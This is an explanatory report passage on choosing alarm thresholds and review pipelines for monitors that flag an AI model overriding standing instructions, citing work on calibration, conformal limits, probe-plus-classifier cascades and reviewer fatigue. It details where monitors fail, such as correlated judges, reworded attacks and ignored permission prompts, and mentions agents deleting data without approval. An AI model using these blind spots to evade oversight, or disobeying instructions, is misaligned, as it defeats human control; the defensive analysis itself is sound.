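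If π is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with the training prevalence, correct every probability, take the average as the new prevalence, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. On artificial data with a true prevalence of 10%, the method estimated 14.7%. Correcting with this estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% with the true prevalence. But an error of several percentage points would be far too large when the prevalence of overrides is 0.1%, so an estimate from human labels is safer.

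Another approach is to change the proportions of the training set so that the usual threshold of 0.5 is right for the deployment. Elkan's formula implies that this would require about ten ordinary turns per override. But Elkan found that such rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods, and recommends training on the data as given and using the resulting probabilities to make decisions.

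### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the turns with an estimated probability of 1% contain an override. A probe can rank turns well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose only 80% of the turns that the probe scores at 0.91 on balanced data contain an override. The odds are then 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and in the deployment only 0.4% of such turns contain an override, too few to justify reading them.

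High outputs need the most care, because small differences between them correspond to large differences in odds. An output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, while 0.99 means 99 to 1, which is eleven times higher. In balanced training data, few ordinary turns produce outputs this high, so there is little evidence for telling the two apart.

Reviewers can check the threshold directly by reading turns that score close to it and counting the overrides. If they find 10 in 1,000 such turns, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. This takes 33 hours of reading, but it tests the probability on which the decision depends, without a prior correction or a separate estimate of π.

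Language models' scores can be too coarse for fine adjustments to the alarm threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 different values. Standard calibration methods relabel these values but can't separate emails with the same score, so they led to the same decisions as the raw scores. A method that limits false positives set a stricter threshold for Claude Sonnet 4, which lowered the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. If phishing made up 0.1% of emails, the stricter threshold would raise precision from 2.3% to 9.9%.

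Coarse scores can also make a target false-positive rate impossible to hit exactly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that when a language model gives whole-number scores, lowering the threshold by one step can push the false-positive rate above the target.

### How many ordinary turns it takes to set a 0.1% false-positive rate

Some operators prefer to limit the false-positive rate directly, because they can't put a value on an override. If they collect ordinary turns and choose the threshold that 0.1% of them exceed, the false-positive rate in future traffic will be above 0.1% about half the time, since the threshold is as likely to be too low as too high.

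In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets and a 5% limit. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

Neyman–Pearson classification aims to maximize recall while keeping the false-positive rate below a limit α. Tong and colleagues' method works with any detector that outputs a score. It sets aside some ordinary cases, trains the detector on the rest, and then scores the cases it set aside. One of those scores becomes the threshold, chosen high enough that the actual false-positive rate has at most a probability δ, usually 5%, of exceeding α. Calculating this probability needs only the binomial distribution. With n cases set aside and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the actual rate exceeds α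 only if at least k of the n scores fall in the lowest 1 − α of the distribution of ordinary cases' scores.

Even the highest score isn't a safe threshold if n is too small. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum as

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = 5% and δ = 5%, this is 59 ordinary cases. For α = 0.1% and the same δ, it is 2,995, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three.

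Setting the threshold from the minimum of 2,995 ordinary turns lowers recall. The threshold has to be the highest score among them, which gives an expected false-positive rate of about 0.03% instead of 0.1%. The example detector would then catch about 14% of overrides instead of 22%. With 30,000 ordinary turns, the threshold can be the 21st-highest score, which gives an expected false-positive rate of 0.07% and a recall of about 19%.

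Gao saw a similar effect with a monitor for high-stakes prompts, which had an AUROC of 0.957. Only 69 ordinary cases were available for setting a 5% limit on false positives, so the threshold had to be their highest score. This was far stricter than necessary. On the test set, the false-positive rate was 0.7% and recall was 64%.

The operator can avoid most of the labelling by treating a random sample of real turns as ordinary, since only 0.1% of them contain overrides. Those overrides tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold. In the example, a threshold that 0.1% of all turns exceed has a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, slightly below the intended 0.1%. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the Neyman–Pearson threshold for such mislabelling, which makes the threshold less strict.

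### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer labels. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied it to monitors that check a response while the model writes it. A second model scores the safety of the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold λ. An alarm at any step of a safe response counts as a false alarm, so the limit on false alarms already accounts for repeated checks.

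They choose the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × (false-alarm rate on n safe responses) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The added 1/(n + 1) protects against a calibration sample that happens to look too good. For ε = 0.1%, the formula requires at least 999 safe responses, even if none of them sets off an alarm.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 999 responses, there is still a 37% chance that the operator's threshold has a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the rate below ε with high probability. It raised fewer correct alarms because its threshold is stricter.

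In their experiments, one fixed threshold did about as well as more complex monitors on most datasets, and it usually raised alarms earlier. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The fixed threshold caught about 80% of Mistral-7B's incorrect mathematics solutions, but only 32% of the harmful conversations in a red-teaming dataset, where a more complex monitor caught 54%. A limit of 20% is reasonable for Mistral because it got 74% of the problems wrong. In the invented deployment, the same limit would allow about 20,000 false alarms a day, and precision would be 0.4% even with a recall of 80%.

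None of these limits guarantees precision. Similarly, for models that answer only when they are confident, limiting the error rate among accepted answers requires a different method from limiting the average loss over all questions (*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, 2026).

### Guaranteeing recall as well

A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed overrides, since a detector that never raises an alarm would meet it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore set both a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum recall. Their probe reads the hidden states of a model that controls a robot and tries to predict failures, such as a missed grasp, before they happen. The calibration method looks for thresholds that, with 90% confidence, meet both limits,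 counting only failures predicted in advance towards recall, and it gives no threshold if it finds none.

Putting the two limits into the precision formula gives a minimum precision. For the robots, this minimum was between 58% and 71%, because failures were common. The strictest false-positive limit in the experiments was 10%. With that limit and a prevalence of 0.1%, the minimum precision would be no more than 1%, even with perfect recall.

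Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80% also requires at least 14 labelled overrides, even if the detector catches every one. To find that many, reviewers would have to read about 14,000 randomly chosen turns from the deployment.

### What breaks each guarantee

| Method | What it guarantees | Minimum data for a 0.1% false-positive limit | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | The highest expected gain, if π, c, B and the probabilities are right | Not applicable | A change in π, in costs or in either class of turns |
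| Review budget | Roughly the planned number of alarms | Unlabelled scores only | A change in traffic volume or in the scores of ordinary turns |
| Neyman–Pearson | False-positive rate below the limit for 95% of calibration samples | 2,995 ordinary turns | New kinds of ordinary turns |
| Conformal risk control | False-positive rate below the limit on average over calibration samples | 999 ordinary turns | New kinds of ordinary turns |
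| Joint limits | False-positive rate and recall both within their limits, with a chosen confidence | Ordinary turns and labelled overrides | New kinds of ordinary turns or overrides |

A threshold set by a false-positive limit doesn't move when only π changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with a simulation in which the ordinary class shrinks to half the size of the other. The Neyman–Pearson threshold stays at 1.65, with a false-positive rate of 5%, while the threshold that maximises accuracy moves to 0.65, where the rate is 26%. The fixed threshold is safer in this respect, but the operator doesn't automatically review more turns when overrides become more common.

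New kinds of turns are a more serious problem. Gao calibrated probes on an agent benchmark to raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but they raised them in 19% to 20% of the test cases. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. Another probe in the same experiment had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when the false alarm limit was 5%.

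The robot probe stayed within both limits in every certified run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it stayed within the false-positive limit in 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the target, compared with at most 21% for two simpler conformal methods. Part of this advantage arises because the probe gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs.

Thresholds sometimes transfer to conditions they weren't set on. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets conformal limits for agents' tool calls, and its separate thresholds for each field of a call met a 2% limit in all 24 tests on unfamiliar sets of tools. But one threshold set on verbatim attacks exceeded its limit when attackers reworded their text. Its violation rate averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating brought the rate down to 0.06% or less.

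Operators can notice some of these changes without new labels. At the cost-rule threshold, 57 of 1,600 daily alarms are real, so if overrides doubled, the total would rise by less than 4%. If alarms double after an update, the cause is almost certainly a change in ordinary turns, and the threshold needs recalibrating.

### Different actions need different thresholds

An alarm doesn't have to go to a reviewer. The system can record the turn, ask the user, pause the agent until someone has checked it, or block the action. These responses differ in how much they cost and how much harm they prevent, so each needs its own threshold. A more drastic action is better than a milder one when

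p > extra cost / extra value

The next table uses invented costs to apply this to the deployment. Pausing costs $2 for the review and $5 for the delay, but it prevents more harm than reviewing afterward.

| Probability of an override | Best action | Cost per turn | Value if the turn is an override | Turns a day | Overrides among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | None | $0 | $0 | 87,700 | 12 |
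| 0.1% to 1% | Log for later | $0.01 | $10 | 10,800 | 32 |
| 1% to 5% | Review afterwards | $2 | $200 | 1,290 | 26 |
| 5% to 13% | Pause until reviewed | $7 | $300 | 175 | 13 |
| Above 13% | Block | $20 | $400 | 62 | 16 |

Even at the strictest threshold, about three quarters of the blocked turns contain no override, so the cost of a wrong block matters a great deal. If developers could reduce it from $20 to $4, blocking would be the best action for every turn with more than about a 1% chance of containing an override, and nobody would need to review or pause any turns.

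Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is designed to limit the disruption from false alarms. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier blocks dangerous actions but lets the session continue. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. If a tool's output contains suspicious text, the system only adds a warning.

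The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 such calls would have at least one wrong block. That would be intolerable if each wrong block ended the session, but here it leads to a single retry. When an alarm does stop a whole session, the limit on false alarms should be set per session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets its thresholds this way for the same reason.

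Asking the user may prevent little harm, even though it seems to take little effort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each got one prompt per session to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

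If users caught 13.6% of overrides in the deployment, asking them would be worth about $27 per override instead of $200. Even at $0.50 per question, asking would be worth its cost only when the probability of an override is above 1.8%, and at those probabilities a $2 review is the better choice. Each unnecessary question probably also makes the next one less effective, so a low threshold for asking reduces the value of asking.

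## Can further checks turn a stream of mostly false alarms into a usable one?

Further checks can raise precision a great deal without a better detector, if they don't repeat the detector's mistakes. An operator can score only the turns in which an override is possible, or run a slower check on each alarm before anyone reads it. Either step can miss some real overrides. The people who read the remaining alarms also make mistakes, and experiments suggest that they are more likely to miss a real override when real ones are rare.

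### Scoring only turns with a conflict

Any alarm on a turn without a conflict between an instruction and a habit is false, so scoring only the turns with a conflict removes false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily turns in the invented deployment contain a conflict, including all 100 overrides. If a detector with a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 3% scores only those 2,000 turns, it flags 97 overrides and 57 of the 1,900 turns in which the model obeyed the instruction. Precision rises from 3.1% to 63% because overrides make up 5% of the scored turns instead of 0.1%.

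A real filter would miss some conflicts and keep some turns that contain none. The table is based on the assumption that the filter misses overrides at the same rate as other conflicts.

| Conflict filter | Turns scored | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 97 | 2,997 | 3.1% |
| Perfect | 2,000 | 97 | 57 | 63% |
| Misses 10% of conflicts, keeps 1% of other turns | 2,780 | 87 | 81 | 52% |
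| Misses 10% of conflicts, keeps 5% of other turns | 6,700 | 87 | 198 | 31% |
| Misses 10% of conflicts, keeps 20% of other turns | 21,400 | 87 | 639 | 12% |

Wrongly keeping turns without a conflict lowers precision the most, because there are 98,000 such turns. Missed conflicts lower recall, and no later step can recover the 10 overrides they contain.

The filter helps less if the detector already flags few turns without a conflict. If it flags 0.1% of them and 3% of obeyed conflicts, a perfect filter removes only 98 false alarms and raises precision from 38% to 63%.

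OpenAI uses a similar filter against misuse. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Only conversations on those topics go to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the response.

A monitor can recognise a topic more easily than a conflict between an instruction and the model's habits, which it can't find by comparing messages. An operator could find these conflicts in advance by running typical tasks without each standing instruction, as *Harness-IF* did, and listing the instructions that the model breaks when it isn't given them. The filter would then only have to decide whether a turn falls under a listed instruction. None of the studies described here has tested this for overrides, and the list would omit any habit that didn't show up in the trial tasks.

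Filters that need little compute have failed on other tasks. *WebOverlay* (2026) put one in front of a model that finds pop-ups covering web pages. The filter gave nearly every page a score close to 0.5. With a threshold that missed no pop-ups, it passed 98.9% of the 2,364 pages on to the model. With a threshold that halved the traffic, it missed about a third of the pop-ups.

In *Escalate or Close* (2026), the choice of filter mattered most for unfamiliar web attacks. When a fast model called Jev screened all traffic, it escalated 99% of traversal attacks, a family held out of training. When a lightweight model first discarded the 80% of traffic it scored as least suspicious, the share escalated fell to 79% with one such model and 19% with another. With a set of rules trained without any attacks as the filter, the share was 97%. On recent real exploits, however, Jev and the rules together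 escalated only 29% of authentication bypasses, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same as harmless traffic.

A filter can also be too weak to help much. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain problems with the model's behavior. If overrides followed the same pattern, scoring only those conversations would raise precision from 3.1% to about 6%. It would also miss overrides that users didn't mind or notice.

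### A second check on each alarm

The alternative is to score every turn and check the alarms. The detector with an AUROC of 0.95 raises 57 real and 1,548 false alarms a day at the threshold set by the cost rule. Suppose a slower check, such as a language-model judge with access to the whole session, has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Alarms that reach reviewers | Real | False | Precision |
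|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 57 | 1,548 | 3.5% |
| Check makes independent mistakes | 51 | 77 | 40% |
| Check passes 30% of the false alarms | 51 | 464 | 10% |

In the last row, the judge tends to be wrong about the same turns as the detector, so precision is only a quarter of what would be expected from the judge's own error rates.

If the check's mistakes are independent of the detector's, reviewers can read all the remaining alarms within the earlier budget of 200 a day and see 51 overrides. Without the check, the 200 highest-scoring turns contain only 27.

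The check can also save more money than it costs. If a review costs $2 and a caught override is worth $200, the check loses about six overrides, worth $1,140, but avoids 1,476 reviews, saving $2,950. Even the check that shares mistakes avoids about 1,090 reviews, saving $2,180, and would be worth running at up to about 65 cents per alarm.

A cheap check also makes a lower first threshold worthwhile. The lower threshold, which suits balanced classes, raises 12,300 alarms and loses $7,100 a day if people read them all. A check that costs 5 cents and makes independent mistakes would cut these to about 690 alarms, 79 of them real, and turn the loss into a gain of about $13,800 a day. With the same check, the original threshold would gain $9,900. This assumes that the check works equally well on the extra, lower-scoring alarms.

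### When likelihood ratios multiply

The probability that an override sets off both the detector and the check is

P(both | override) = P(detector | override) × P(check | detector, override)

The last term is the check's recall among overrides that the detector has already flagged. The same equation holds for turns without an override. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of passing both steps:

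[P(detector | override) / P(detector | no override)] × [P(check | detector, override) / P(check | detector, no override)]

This product is always correct, but a published test of the check normally gives its error rates over all turns, not just those the detector flagged. The two sets of rates match only if the detector and the check are conditionally independent, meaning that within each class (overrides and non-overrides), an alarm from one doesn't change the probability of an alarm from the other. The detector and the check may still agree on many turns because both respond to overrides.

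In the example, the detector's likelihood ratio is about 37 and the check's is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Multiplying both by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 2 to 3, or a precision of 40%. If the check passes 30% of the false alarms instead of 5%, its ratio falls from 18 to 3.

Moderate overlap is enough to reach 30%. Suppose the check repeats the detector's result on 26% of the false alarms and is independent of it on the rest. It then passes 26% plus 5% of the remaining 74%, which is about 30%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language-model tools for security testing, describes overlap with a similar parameter. It calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency" and warns that they tend to fail on the same inputs.

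That is too pessimistic if the prompts set different tasks, because in Tang and colleagues' study GPT-5.4 removed many of its own false positives on a second pass.

A check that isn't a language model may be less likely than a second model to repeat the first model's errors. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI systems. A model kept 13,141 items, and a template check reduced them to 5,251. People read all 5,251 and confirmed 2,281, or 43%. If none of the discarded items were real, precision before the template check was 17%.

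Precision was still very low for the rarest category. Reviewers confirmed 32 of 1,019 items the model labelled as attacks. They also found 11 attacks among items with other labels, which a team reading only the attack alarms would have missed.

The safest way to predict the combined precision of the detector and the check is to test the check on the detector's actual alarms. If people label 300 false alarms and the check wrongly confirms 15 of them, its false-positive rate on such alarms is 5%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The deployment produces that many false alarms in a few hours of traffic, but reading them takes ten hours.

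### Probes followed by larger classifiers

AI laboratories already combine detectors that use little compute with ones that use more, mostly against misuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An early version ran a small language model on all traffic and sent about 10% to a larger one. The small model used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but accounted for 77% of their combined compute because it ran on every exchange.

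The later version replaces the small model with a linear probe. The probe uses hidden states that the main model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single classifier on everything.

Despite its savings, the new system flagged slightly more production traffic than the single classifier did (0.05% compared with 0.038%). Its flag rate limits the false-positive rate to about 0.05%, but it doesn't determine precision, because nobody knows how many real attacks the traffic contained.

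For escalated exchanges, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. Averaging lets a very confident classifier score outweigh an uncertain probe score, which combining two yes-or-no decisions can't do. In a separate test, a probe combined with a small classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined. The probe's and small classifier's scores were also less correlated than the two classifiers' scores. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result concerns shared misses more than shared false alarms, which matter more when overrides are rare.

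*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a probe and a language-model monitor together did better than either alone, even when the monitor was weaker than the probe. The monitor checked only the cases where the probe was least certain.

Kramár and colleagues used a similar arrangement to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. Their system uses the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars overlapped. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also did better than Flash alone.

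When overrides are rare, an operator would do better to check even the turns with very high scores than to accept those scores without a check. In the invented deployment, only 16 of the 62 highest-scoring turns contain an override.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a monitor for its internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions). The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behavior.

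Even if all the alerts were false, the false-positive rate at that severity would be at most about 0.01% per trajectory. That is low enough for people to read every alert, but precision can't be calculated from these figures. If 500 alerts came from red-teaming and were all correct, and 50 of the other 500, from ordinary work, were correct, precision would be 55% overall but only 10% on ordinary work.

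Recall is also unknown. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but employees mostly notice conspicuous problems. If people read 3,000 random trajectories that had raised no alert and found nothing, the number of missed cases could still be as high as 10,000 in every 10 million, by the rule of three.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much alert counts depend on the severity threshold. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model and simulated tools. The monitor assigned the two lowest severity levels to 13.62% of tasks, and severity 3 or higher to 34 tasks, or 0.063%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 flags at severity 3 or higher. Severity 3 includes deleting cloud data without approval.

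These counts include any false alarms from the monitor, which could distort the comparison. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of tasks for both models, about 27 flags in each count would be false. The real cases would then have fallen from 46 to 7, a proportionally much larger drop than in the raw counts. The monitor has assigned severity 4, for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, only in synthetic tests or as a false alarm, so that level's precision on real traffic has been zero.

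OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the internal system as of October 2026: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. More layers can remove more false alarms, but they can also lose more real cases. If each of the four automated layers saw only what the previous one had passed on and kept 90% of the real cases, about 66% of those cases would reach people.

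OpenAI has also extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, sometimes after harm has occurred. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means an agent's actions need review but doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed.

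### Reviewers miss more when real cases are rare

The calculations so far assume that people recognise every override they read, but experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in images and varied how often a target was present. When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found this low-prevalence effect with driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

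The participants in these studies weren't reading transcripts, so the size of the effect for overrides is a guess. But the effect could strengthen the case for a second check. Suppose 3.5% of alarms are real without the check, and reviewers miss 30% of the overrides among them. They would recognise about 40 of 57. Suppose the check discards six of those overrides but raises the share of real alarms to 40%, and reviewers then miss only 7%. They would recognise about 48 of the remaining 51.

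The effect can also bias estimates of the override rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. Targets are similarly rare for reviewers who read random turns. If they miss 30% of the overrides in their sample, the estimated rate will be 30% too low, and statistical intervals won't reveal the error.

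Inattention seems to be part of the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

### Alarm fatigue

Frequent false alarms can also make people less responsive to real ones. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff respond to alarms slowly, silence them or switch them off. The precision of hospital alarms is therefore often higher than the 3.5% in the example, and people still stop responding to them.

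The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts. Their effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some nurses came to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signalled a patient's decline.

Dismissal rates alone are weaker evidence of fatigue. At two academic medical centres, doctors dismissed 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. But those alerts are often not specific enough to be useful, so many of the dismissals may have been correct. To show fatigue, a study has to establish that people dismiss more of the real alarms as false ones increase.

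Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms for alert fatigue. One is overload, from too much work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, and the other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A second check would reduce overload, but combining repeated alarms from the same session into one may help more with desensitisation.

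### Seeded cases, batches and evidence

Operators can mix known overrides into the alarms and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on people searching for a rare T among Ls. Known targets followed by feedback reduced misses, but when there were two rare targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look for the features of the known targets, since they did not inspect more items or become more willing to report a target.

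Seeded overrides should cover many kinds of instruction, or reviewers may get better at finding only the kinds they have practised on. They also measure how often reviewers miss an override. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded cases, their recall is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. Their recall on real overrides may be lower, since those may be less obvious than the seeded ones. The precision figures must exclude seeded cases.

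The evidence for batching is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. A team could start each shift with such a burst of labelled transcripts. If this led reviewers to confirm more false alarms, a second person could recheck the alarms they confirmed.

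Incentives may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, again in laboratory search tasks.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an alarm is common, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. In some of its products, OpenAI lets users read an explanation of why it paused a conversation, look at the agent's actions and decide whether to resume. It hasn't shown that this improves their decisions. For an override, the useful evidence would be the instruction and the part of the response that seems to break it. If seeing these cut a review from two minutes to thirty seconds, reviewers could check 800 alarms in the time that 200 would otherwise take. But a plausible explanation could also persuade them to confirm a false alarm. An operator can test for both effects by including seeded overrides and known false alarms among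 the alarms, showing the evidence for a random half, and comparing reviewers' speed and mistakes with and without it.
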